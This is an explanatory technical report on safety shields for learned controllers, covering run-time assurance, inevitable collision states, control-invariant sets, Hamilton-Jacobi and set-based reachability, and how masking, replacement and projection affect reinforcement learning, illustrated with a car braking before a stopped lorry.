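# Safety Shields for Collision-Free Control: How They Work, How They Are Certified and What They Cost

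## What a safety shield is

A safety shield is a component that sits between the part of a machine that decides what to do and the brakes, motors or control surfaces that carry out the decision. It checks each command before it takes effect, passing on those it can show to be safe and replacing the others with safe ones. Engineers build shields for cars, aircraft, drones and robots, often to prevent collisions. Control engineers usually call a shield a "safety filter", and aerospace engineers speak of "run-time assurance". With a shield, the deciding part can be a large neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the case for safety depends on a simpler component that people can check.

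### The control loop

A car is driving down a straight lane towards a stopped lorry. In this simplified example, the state consists of two numbers, the distance to the lorry and the car's speed. Ten times a second, the car's computer reads its sensors, estimates the state and picks an acceleration between −8 m/s² (hard braking) and +3 m/s². The acceleration it picks is the action, and the whole range is the action space. The car then moves, which changes the state before the next reading. The rule that turns each state into an action is the policy, or controller.

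A learned policy gets its rule from data. In imitation learning, it copies recorded drivers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, often in simulation, and adjusts itself to collect more of the numerical reward it receives after each one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard model for this, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from the current state after a given action, and a reward for each step. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

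An optimised policy chooses each action at decision time. It uses a model of how the car moves to search for the sequence of actions over the next few seconds that minimises an objective function. Model predictive control carries out the first action in the sequence, then searches again from the new state. Tree search explores a branching set of possible futures. Learned and optimised policies overlap in practice, since a search can use learned components. A shield can treat both types the same way because it checks only the action the policy outputs.

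### Why tests and penalties leave room for a crash

Suppose the developers drive the car at the lorry n times and it stops every time. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, according to *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and fifty with a rate as high as 5.8%. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation as one in a billion. By the same formula, a developer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show that by testing alone.

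The bound also covers only the conditions of the test. A wet road needs a new test, and so, strictly, does a retrained policy. This limitation applies even to a very large fleet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) concedes that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and the company uses simulation to look for the rarest ones.

Penalising crashes during training also fails because a policy that maximises expected return trades the risk of a crash against other rewards. If a crash loses 1,000 points and a faster approach to the lorry earns one extra point, the faster approach increases expected return whenever it adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, and in a small problem with an exact solution, a large enough penalty could rule out every such risk. But nobody solves driving exactly.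 The network only approximates the best policy, and a learner that has to discover the penalty by trial and error must crash to find it.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show the trade-off in a simple simulation. A drone has to deliver a package across a grid of buildings while wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course, and hitting a building reduces its reward. Despite this penalty, the drone without a shield learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, at a relatively high risk of collision.

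### Three kinds of promise

Work on safe control makes promises of quite different strength, sometimes under the same name.

The weakest is less harm on average. A constrained Markov decision process gives it a mathematical form. Developers attach a second number to every step, a cost c (say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise), and cap its expected total over an episode of T steps:

maximise J_R subject to J_C = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

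Here J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the budget. Some versions discount later costs, as with rewards. One common training method maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d) and raises the weight λ whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget, so the penalty tunes itself. Another, Constrained Policy Optimization, limits how far each update can move the policy so that the policy stays close to satisfying the constraint. Gao and colleagues report that in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks, learners without a constraint earned high returns but broke the safety limits. Learners trained with the self-tuning penalty kept to the limits more consistently than those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization.

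Neither method guarantees that a particular journey will be collision-free. With d = 0.01, the budget permits an average of one collision per hundred approaches, in any conditions. A car that always stops in time on dry roads but hits the lorry whenever there is ice meets the budget, provided there is ice on no more than one approach in a hundred. Approximation and sampling errors can also push the true average over the limit.

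Measured improvements belong in this class too, even when a shield produced them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) put a shield around a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.35% to 50.43%, but collisions still occurred in 27.27% of episodes, down from 65.62%. In *CarryOn* (2026), a real robot moved a carrot past an obstacle it had not encountered in training. It avoided contact in 0 of 20 attempts without a shield and 20 of 20 with one, but a failure rate of 13.9% remains possible after twenty clean runs.

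A stronger guarantee limits the probability of harm. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the agent can then continue in a way that keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a threshold ε. The definition needs a time limit because, over an unlimited future, an event with any fixed chance per step eventually happens. The drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used h = 20. With ε = 0, the drone flew around the buildings and earned a lower reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, kept a little more clearance than the unshielded drone, and learned faster than it did without a shield.

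The shield applies this ceiling afresh at every step, so the total risk can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action carries a 10% chance of disaster and the specification allows at most 10% over four steps. A shield of their type permits the risky action at each step, since the policy could always behave carefully from then on. A policy that takes the risk all four times faces a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster. It therefore matters whether a probabilistic guarantee covers one decision, one journey or the life of the machine. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) offers probabilistic guarantees for robot arms, and the results of its trials in simulation and on hardware were consistent with those guarantees. Its method reduced performance less than half as much as the best earlier safeguards did.

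The strongest guarantee is that no harm will occur if stated assumptions hold. For example, a shield might guarantee that the car never touches the lorry if the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s², the distance reading is correct and the lorry stays where it is. Because the guarantee is deduced from these assumptions, a collision can happen only if one of them is false or the proof contains an error. Könighofer and colleagues stress that such guarantees are "always relative to the world model". A shield can keep the car out of every state that its model labels a collision, but it cannot correct a camera that fails to recognise the lorry. If other aircraft can behave in any way, a drone may have no action that rules out a collision, and the shield can then at best bound the probability of one.

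Most of this report concerns the third promise, because it is the only one of the three that rules a collision out.

### Where the shield sits

Hobbs and colleagues describe the shield as a function that takes the state x and the action the policy wants, u_des, and outputs the action the machine will actually perform, u_act. Without a shield, the policy's action goes straight to the machine. The shield's first aim is to keep the machine safe, and its second is to keep u_act as close to u_des as safety allows.

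The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the lorry, when the policy selects an acceleration of +1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the car would be 38 m from the lorry and need about 25.3 m to stop, so the shield allows the action. If the car were 26.5 m from the lorry, the same action would leave only 24.5 m to stop, so the shield would block it. A shield that can only switch to full braking would stop the car 1.5 m short of the lorry. A shield that makes the smallest sufficient change would brake at about 2 m/s² and check again at the next step.

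Shielding differs from verifying the policy before deployment because this calculation does not depend on how the policy works. To verify the policy, engineers would have to prove that it picks a harmless action in every state it can meet. Hobbs and colleagues observe that such a proof is often infeasible for neural networks because they are large and constantly change. Engineers must still verify the shield in advance, but that work does not grow with the policy's size, and they need not repeat it after each retraining.

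An alarm may detect the same danger as a shield, but it has no authority to act. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot blacked out in a turn. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from the instructor had no effect, and an automatic system then pulled the aircraft out of its dive. Gao and colleagues make the general point that detection prevents harm only when some component has the authority and time to intervene.

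Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using a shield where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller, because a shield adds cost, complexity and more parts that can fail. They think that even with a shield, developers need some confidence in the policy behind it.

### From Simplex to shielded learning

The older line of work comes from control engineering and aerospace. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine. When a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach its safety limits, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup. Run-time assurance extended the idea to any main controller, including a human pilot, and to milder corrections than switching controllers. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers in many fields have independently developed it under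 names such as emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution.

The word "shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed automatically generating a component from a written specification and attaching it to a running system to enforce safety. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper that appeared in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2018. They compute the shield before training by solving a game in which the environment is the opponent. The game is built from safety rules written in a formal language and a coarse model of the environment.

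Their example is a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens, so a check that reacts only to signs of trouble comes too late. They also required the shield to forbid an action only if it could endanger safety, and to work during training as well as afterwards. Protection during training matters for a robot that learns on real hardware, where early mistakes break things.

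The two lines of work have since merged. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) treats Alshiekh-style shields, backup-policy switching and control-theoretic barrier functions as one literature on methods that secure a learned controller at run time without changing its training.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Shielded reinforcement learning began in computer games, and Könighofer and colleagues describe its move into robotics and driving as first steps. Companies that put learned drivers on the road have come to use a similar design. Waymo runs a separate onboard layer, which it calls a "hard backstop", to check every trajectory its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still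 hallucinate and that a car on the road can't start over when they do.

Waymo's layer sits where a shield would, but the company describes it as AI-based and supports its safety case with crash data, which is evidence for the first kind of promise. Other firms rely more on fixed rules. Urmson (2024) explains in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that Aurora's driverless trucks learn from expert drivers but treat hard rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants the system must obey. Torc, also in trucking, backs its learned software with deterministic guardrails. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. None of these descriptions includes a theorem about collisions.

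In robotics, researchers now add shields to policies that other people trained. *Shield-Loco* (2026) wraps a learned walking policy for a four-legged robot. When the shield predicts an imminent violation, it searches for other footholds. It substantially reduced violations in simulation and in real-world trials. Shielding tools are also getting easier to use. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a researcher can add a shield to an ordinary Python training script in three steps, and the tool generates the formal model of the environment automatically. The paper demonstrates it in small grid worlds where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer.

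## Which states and actions count as safe

The simplest rule for a shield, allowing any action that causes no contact before the next decision, can intervene too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the car from the previous section is 22 m from the stopped lorry and travelling at 20 m/s. In the next tenth of a second it moves about 2 m whichever action it takes, so the rule allows all of them. But the car needs 25 m to stop, so even if it immediately brakes at the full 8 m/s², it will hit the lorry 1.6 seconds later at about 7 m/s. The rule blocks nothing until the lorry is a metre or two away, when blocking no longer helps. An action can violate no constraint when the machine takes it and still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

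Checking further ahead helps only if the planner's horizon is long enough. After one second of full braking, the car is still 6 m short of the lorry, so a planner with a one-second horizon finds no collision. But the car is still moving at 12 m/s and needs another 9 m to stop, so it will hit the lorry. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, argues that a robot must consider its own dynamics and the future motion of the objects around it, and must in general reason over an infinite horizon. He accepts a finite horizon when nothing else moves, provided it covers the time the robot needs to stop, which is 2.5 seconds for this car.

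### Inevitable collision states

At 22 m and 20 m/s, the car has not hit anything, but it is in an inevitable collision state, which means that every available sequence of actions leads to a collision at some time. That time can differ between sequences. For example, the car hits the lorry later if it brakes than if it coasts. Fraichard and Asama (2004) introduced the concept in *Inevitable collision states*.

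On a straight lane with a stationary lorry ahead, the car's best option is to brake as hard as possible. If g is the gap, v the speed and b the maximum braking, the stopping distance is v²/(2b). A collision is inevitable whenever g ≤ v²/(2b), counting a stop exactly at the lorry's bumper as a collision. With b = 8 m/s², the dangerous zone is 6.25 m long at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s.

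The zone is harder to describe when the machine can also turn. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, notes that a robot moving in two dimensions can swerve around a small obstacle, so its direction of travel matters as well as its speed. He also gives a harder case, in which a small aeroplane flies into a network of cave corridors. If it will eventually hit a wall however it flies, the whole cave belongs to the zone, and so does every state outside the cave from which the aeroplane can't avoid entering.

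For some machines, the unsafe region is just the obstacle itself. A robot that can stop instantly is safe as long as it isn't touching anything, and engineers often model robot arms this way by assuming the joints reach any commanded velocity at once. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) criticizes some papers for stating a theorem for machines with inertia and then demonstrating it on a model like this, where a simple geometric check would have prevented the collisions. Such a demonstration is poor evidence that the method would work on a car, which can't stop instantly.

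### Control-invariant sets

A shield has to keep the machine out of inevitable collision states for as long as it runs. It does this by confining the machine to a control-invariant set. Every state in this set is collision-free, and from each one, some choice of actions keeps the machine in the set forever.

For the car, one such set contains every state with g > v²/2b. It qualifies because full braking keeps the margin, g − v²/2b, constant. When the car brakes fully for a time τ, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by vτ − bτ²/2. A car that starts with a margin of 2 m therefore stops 2 m from the lorry and can stay there.

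The larger set of all states with g > 0 is collision-free but not control-invariant, because it includes the car at 22 m and 20 m/s. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) warn against confusing the two properties. Their example is a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

Some control-invariant sets are very small. In a static environment, the states in which a robot stands still without touching anything form one, since the robot can remain in them by never moving. Hsu and colleagues remark that it is usually easy to find some safe set but hard to find one large enough to be useful. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stand still, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses periodic sets, in which the aircraft can keep repeating a path clear of the terrain.

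There is always a single largest control-invariant set, written Ω*. It is the union of all control-invariant sets, which is itself control-invariant because the machine can follow the actions that work for whichever set it is in. When the model contains no uncertainty, Ω* consists of exactly the collision-free states that are not inevitable collision states. Each of these states has at least one endless collision-free path, and so does every later state on that path. For the car, Ω* is the set g > v²/2b, since every state outside it leads to a crash.

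Uncertainty makes Ω* smaller. If the brakes might deliver anything between 7 and 8 m/s², the car may need up to 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 27 m, a collision is then possible but not inevitable, and a shield that guarantees no collisions must keep the car out of that state too.

### The induction argument

Let Ω be any control-invariant set. For each state x in Ω, let A(x) be the set of actions after which every possible next state is also in Ω. The shield lets only these actions through. The proof that no collision follows is short:

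1. The machine starts in a state that belongs to Ω.
2. Suppose it is in Ω at step k. Because Ω is control-invariant, A(x) contains at least one action, so the shield has something to let through. Whichever of these actions it lets through, the machine is still in Ω at step k + 1.
3. It follows by induction that the machine is in Ω at every step. No state in Ω is a collision, so no collision ever occurs.

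This argument does not depend on the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the machine also stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces.

The proof applies only if the car is in a safe state when the shield is switched on. It does not cover a car that is already 22 m from the lorry at 20 m/s, although full braking would still reduce the speed of the impact.

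The argument also covers only the moments of decision. Hsu and colleagues caution that designers who reason in steps must make sure nothing goes wrong between steps. The car meets this requirement because it never reverses, so the gap can only shrink during a step. If the gap is positive at the end of a step, it was positive throughout.

Most of the work goes into showing that Ω is control-invariant given the limits of the brakes or motors. Kim describes papers that skip this step, assume that a controller exists which keeps the machine in the set, and conclude that the machine is safe. To show how empty this reasoning is, he imagines a particle that counts as safe under the assumption even though it is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s².

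### One decision, step by step

The car is now 27.2 m from the lorry, still travelling at 20 m/s, and its controller selects an action every 0.1 seconds. For each possible action, the shield calculates how far the car would travel before the next decision and how much distance it would then need to stop from its new speed. An action is safe if these two distances add up to less than the gap.

| Acceleration | Travel in 0.1 s | New speed | Stopping distance | Total needed | Allowed? |
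|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 m/s² | 1.96 m | 19.2 m/s | 23.04 m | 25.00 m | Yes |
| 0 (coasting) | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 25.00 m | 27.00 m | Yes |
| +2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 25.50 m | 27.51 m | No |
| +3 m/s² | 2.02 m | 20.3 m/s | 25.76 m | 27.77 m | No |

Accelerating at 2 m/s² is unsafe because the extra speed lengthens the stopping distance by half a metre, even though it adds only a centimetre to the distance travelled in this step. Any acceleration from about 0.78 m/s² down to full braking is safe. If the car coasts, it will be 25.2 m from the lorry at the next decision, with a margin of 0.2 m, and will then have to brake.

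Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved the general rule with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model a robot may accelerate at its maximum rate A only if its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aτ²/2 + τv)

where τ is the longest time between decisions. The first term is the room needed to stop from the current speed. The second covers the distance the robot travels before it can decide again, plus the extra braking distance for any speed it gains meanwhile. With A = 2 the formula gives the table's 27.51 m. Because the proof uses symbols instead of numbers, it holds for any speed, braking power or reaction time, and it covers curved paths as well as straight ones. The fact that Mitsch and colleagues prove to hold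 throughout every run is that the distance exceeds v²/2b, which is the car's control-invariant set again.

### Truly safe and verified-safe actions

An action is truly safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect shield, one that passes every truly safe action unchanged and overrides only the rest, exists in principle. But engineers would have to know Ω* exactly to build one, and for most machines they don't.

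In practice, a shield relies on a check, and the actions that pass it are the verified-safe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes these as a subset of the truly safe actions, which are in turn a subset of all actions. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The first model by Mitsch and colleagues shows how a check can reject truly safe actions. The model keeps its proof simple by letting a moving robot choose only between full braking and full acceleration. For a car with a top acceleration of 3 m/s², the formula requires 27.77 m for full acceleration. At 27.2 m the model therefore permits only full braking, although coasting is truly safe. Their later models drop this simplification. A shield's permissiveness is how many of the truly safe actions its check allows.

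### Solving a worst-case game backwards

The car's safe set came from school physics. For a machine with more complicated motion, engineers can compute it with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between two players. One player picks the machine's actions and tries to avoid a collision, while the other picks disturbances, such as gusts of wind or weak brakes, and tries to cause one. In an example from *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), two aircraft have to stay five miles apart, and the second aircraft is the opponent.

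The opponent chooses its move knowing the machine's current action. This is because the guarantee has to cover whichever possible gust would be worst for that action. As Bansal and colleagues explain, it doesn't mean that the wind reacts to the pilot.

The method then turns a yes-or-no question (will there be a collision?) into a number. Let g(x) be the gap in state x, with zero or less meaning a collision, and let V(x, k) be the smallest gap that will occur from step k to the final step K if both sides play as well as they can. At the final step, V(x, K) is simply g(x). For earlier steps, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule

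V(x, k) = min{ g(x), max over actions a of [ min over disturbances w of V(f(x, a, w), k + 1) ] }

where f gives the next state. In words, the smallest gap from now on is either the present one or the smallest one still to come, whichever is less, when the machine chooses the best action and the opponent the worst disturbance. The computer fills in V for every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on backwards. In continuous time the same rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

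For the car at 22 m and 20 m/s, with perfect brakes, V is 22 m if the game ends at once, 6 m if it lasts one second, −2 m for two seconds and −3 m for two and a half. Negative values show how far the car would have run past the lorry's bumper if nothing had stopped it. V stays at −3 m in longer games because the car is stationary by then. This value equals g − v²/2b, the margin from before.

Once V stops changing, the states where it is positive form a control-invariant set, because the rule guarantees that from each of them some action keeps V positive whatever the disturbance. Engineers can therefore do the heavy computation in advance and store V. While the machine is running, the shield looks up V for every state an action could lead to and blocks the action if any value is zero or less.

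Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the standard theorems for deriving safe sets from V lack necessary conditions, which causes problems for states where V is exactly zero. One missing condition is that obstacles include their own boundary, so that touching counts as a collision. With the conditions added, positive values are safe and zero counts as unsafe. In their counterexample for obstacle avoidance, the old theorem treats a collision as unavoidable from a state where the controller can still avoid it. That mistake is harmless for a shield, and Hirsch and colleagues say practitioners need not worry about it right away.

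### Why grids run out

A computer cannot store V for infinitely many states, so the classical method lays a grid over them and calculates V at each grid point. The car has two state variables, gap and speed, so a grid with 100 points along each has 10,000 points. A car that can steer needs at least four variables (two for position, one each for heading and speed), which makes 100 million points. Adding four more for another road user brings the total to 10¹⁶. At eight bytes a point, one copy of V would take up 80,000 terabytes, and the computer would have to update it at every time step. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) names this exponential growth as the reason classical Hamilton-Jacobi methods remain limited to systems with few dimensions.

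Faster hardware raises the limit only slightly, because each extra variable multiplies the work by 100 in this example. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor, and its eight benchmark cases have two, three or four dimensions.

Bansal and colleagues describe ways to handle more dimensions by splitting some systems into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately. Researchers have used these methods to compute exact sets for six- and ten-dimensional models of a quadrotor drone, but the methods work only when the equations of motion can be split this way. Neural networks can handle many more dimensions. Feng and colleagues trained them on problems with up to 80, though a learned V is an estimate that still needs verification before it can support a proof.

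### Following sets of states forwards

Set-based reachability avoids the grid by starting from where the machine is now. The shield takes the set of states the machine could be in, applies the proposed action and computes a set that contains every state that could result. It repeats this for as many steps as needed. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the machine cannot hit one during those steps.

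Suppose the car's sensors measure the 27.2 m gap to within 0.1 m and the speed of 20 m/s to within 0.1 m/s. If the car coasts for a tenth of a second, the gap will be between 25.09 and 25.31 m and the speed between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s. In the worst case, the car has 25.09 m left and needs 25.25 m to stop, so the shield rejects coasting. It allows full braking, because after a tenth of a second the car would have at least 25.13 m left and need at most 23.28 m.

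This check compares the predicted states with a control-invariant set that engineers computed beforehand. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need such a set for all speeds. In this version, the shield predicts the states that would result from the proposed action and a sequence of further actions. It accepts the proposed action if every predicted set of states is safe and the last one lies inside a known safe set, such as the states in which the car is standing still.

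Either way, the shield checks only the current situation, so engineers don't need to know every possible state in advance, as Krasowski notes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so the computer encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box, an ellipsoid or a polytope (a shape with flat sides). Mitsch and colleagues use squares where circles would be exact, which simplifies the arithmetic but increases the required distance by a factor of up to √2. If the rule requires 27.5 m, an obstacle 38 m away on the diagonal can fail it, because it is only 26.9 m away along each axis.

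### Why errors have to forbid

Enclosing the true set in a larger one is called over-approximation. The square can make the shield block a harmless action, which slightly reduces the machine's performance. A shape that was too small could miss a state in which the car hits the lorry. Step 2 of the induction argument would then fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold even if the shield wrongly accepted only one action.

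The model must have the same bias. Krasowski and colleagues require it to be conformant, meaning that its predicted motions include every motion the real machine can make. A conformant model can be much simpler than reality.

A safety check may sample the machine's own actions, but it has to cover all the disturbances. If a shield tries only ten of a car's possible actions and finds one that works, that action is safe, and leaving out the rest only limits the car's choices. But if it tries only ten possible gusts of wind, an eleventh may cause a crash. Sampling actions can still make a collision seem inevitable when an untried action would have prevented it. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) computes inevitable collision states with reachable sets to avoid this limitation.

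Many approximations get the balance wrong in one direction or the other. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most existing methods for approximating inevitable collision states are either overly cautious or fail to guarantee safety. (The viability kernel is another name for the largest control-invariant set.)

Forbidding more states can also be unsafe. Suppose an engineer, as a precaution, removes every state with a speed between 9 and 11 m/s from the car's safe set. Full braking reduces speed by only 0.8 m/s per decision, so a car doing 20 m/s can no longer stop without passing through the forbidden band. The shield would let it brake to just above 11 m/s, where every action either enters the band or uses up the remaining gap. The smaller set contains only safe states, but it is no longer control-invariant. After removing states from a safe set, an engineer therefore has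 to check again that each remaining state has an action that keeps the car within the set.

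## Masking, replacing and correcting actions

After a shield checks which actions it can verify as safe, it must also handle the ones it rejects. Krasowski and colleagues divide the published methods into three groups. Masking lets the policy choose only among the verified-safe actions. Replacement lets the policy choose freely, then swaps a rejected action for some safe one. Projection swaps a rejected action for the nearest safe one.

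The induction argument applies to masking, replacing and correcting, because every action that reaches the machine has passed the check. The choice among them affects how well the machine does its job and how well a policy learns while the shield is running.

### One unsafe command, three outcomes

The car is again 27.2 m from the lorry at 20 m/s, and the policy selects an acceleration of +2 m/s². The verified-safe set A(x) runs from −8 m/s² to about 0.78 m/s².

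Replacement has the simplest formula:

u_act = u_des if u_des is in A(x), and ψ(x) otherwise

Here ψ can be any function that returns a verified-safe action. A failsafe version returns a prepared action, such as full braking. A sampling version draws from A(x), with every safe action equally likely.

Projection solves a small optimisation problem, often a quadratic programme:

u_act = the action a in A(x) that minimises the distance between a and u_des

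Masking changes the policy itself. If the policy assigns a probability π(a|x) to each action on a finite list, the mask sets the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest:

π_m(a|x) = π(a|x) / (sum of π(a′|x) over all a′ in A(x)), for a in A(x)

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 10% to full braking, 30% to coasting, 40% to accelerating at 2 m/s² and 20% to accelerating at 3 m/s². The mask removes both accelerations and rescales the remaining probabilities, so full braking rises to 25% and coasting to 75%.

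A continuous range has no entries to cross out, so Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole action space into the safe set:

u_act = b_min + (u_des − a_min) × (b_max − b_min) / (a_max − a_min)

where a_min and a_max are the limits of the action space, and b_min and b_max those of the safe set. The table compares the results for the car. The last column gives the margin left at the next decision.

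| Method | +2 m/s² becomes | Coasting becomes | Margin after the +2 command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, failsafe | −8 m/s² | Coasting | 2.2 m |
| Replacement, sampling | Anything from −8 to 0.78 m/s² | Coasting | 1.1 m on average |
| Projection | 0.78 m/s² | Coasting | Under 1 mm |
| Masking by rescaling | −0.02 m/s² | −1.61 m/s² | 0.2 m |

Projection stays closest to the action the policy chose, but it uses up the whole margin, so the car has to brake fully at the next decision. Krasowski and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments, where a few consecutive unsafe proposals quickly shrank the safe set to almost nothing. Small numerical errors could then leave the optimisation without a solution. A projecting shield therefore needs a fallback, such as an earlier solution or a failsafe action.

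Rescaling is the only method in the table that also changes safe commands. A policy trained with the mask can learn to allow for this. But if engineers added the mask to an already trained policy, the car would brake at 1.61 m/s² whenever the policy output a command to coast.

Masking also needs more information than failsafe replacement, because it requires all or a large part of the safe set rather than a single safe action. The computation required for failsafe replacement therefore doesn't depend on the number of actions. For masking, the shield can test every action if the list is finite, but with several continuous actuators the safe set may have an awkward shape, and the rescaling formula handles only boxes. Krasowski and colleagues also require the box to have the same centre as the action space, although with a single actuator the arithmetic works for any interval.

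### Which action gets the credit

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using records that contain a state, an action, the next state and the reward. When the shield turns +2 m/s² into 0.78 m/s², the reward and the next state result from 0.78. The programmer has to decide which action goes into the record, and Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

- **Naive:** the record contains the policy's own action, +2, and the reward that 0.78 earned.
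- **Penalty:** the record is the same, except that the reward is lower because the shield intervened.
- **Safe action:** the record contains 0.78 and its reward.
- **Both:** the algorithm learns from two records, one with the penalty and one with the safe action.

Recording the safe action describes what happened more accurately, but it can disrupt on-policy algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is popular in robotics, is one such algorithm. When Krasowski and colleagues used PPO and projection to balance a pendulum, the average reward was −1.14 with safe actions in the records and −0.06 with the policy's own actions (zero is the best possible). Recording the safe action suits off-policy algorithms better, because they can learn from actions that another policy chose.

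With a mask over a finite list of actions, the machine always carries out the action that the policy chose, but the learning rule may need to change. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Under a mask, the algorithm should look for that best action only among the safe ones. Otherwise the estimate may depend on an action that the shield will never allow.

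### Flat spots in the learning signal

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return from each action. The actor is the policy, and training shifts its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Projection can remove the gradient that would improve the policy. Accelerations of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² all become 0.78 m/s², so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). An accurate critic assigns the same value to every acceleration above 0.78 m/s². If the best action is to brake gently, a policy that outputs 2 m/s² gets no signal to lower its output.

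A programmer can instead build the projection into the policy and differentiate through it. By the chain rule, the executed action then changes with the policy's parameters at a rate of

(change in u_act per change in u_des) × (change in u_des per change in the parameters)

Above 0.78, the first factor is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that step, however good the critic is. With several actuators, only the part of the signal perpendicular to the edge of the safe set disappears. In such a state, a car could still learn to steer better but would learn nothing about its speed.

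Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection counts as part of the environment or part of the policy. Like Oh and colleagues' theorem about optimal learning under a filter, this result concerns what a learner can eventually reach, and the two arrangements can still behave differently during training. Markgraf and colleagues tested both on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles and a building's energy system. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, several runs failed to converge when the projection was part of the policy, but none did when it was part of the environment. Their explanation is that a real critic is never perfectly flat, so its errors can leave the policy a gradient to follow, whereas the zero in the chain rule is exact. With A2C, whose policy samples actions at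 random and whose critic values states instead of actions, the two arrangements gave identical results, as they had proved.

Some masks avoid aliasing. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces a "ray mask", which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set along a straight line, so that each output of the policy leads to a different safe action. The paper also proves that PPO's usual gradient formula remains correct with this mask.

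### Why a penalty can help

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract w(u_des − u_act)² from the reward, where w is a weight. With w = 1, the command of +2 m/s² lowers the reward by 1.49 and +3 m/s² lowers it by 4.93. The two commands still move the car identically, but the larger one now gets a lower reward, which steers the policy back towards the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a fixed penalty for each intervention helped. On their quadrotor task, it cut the intervention rate of one version of PPO with projection from 46% to 2%.

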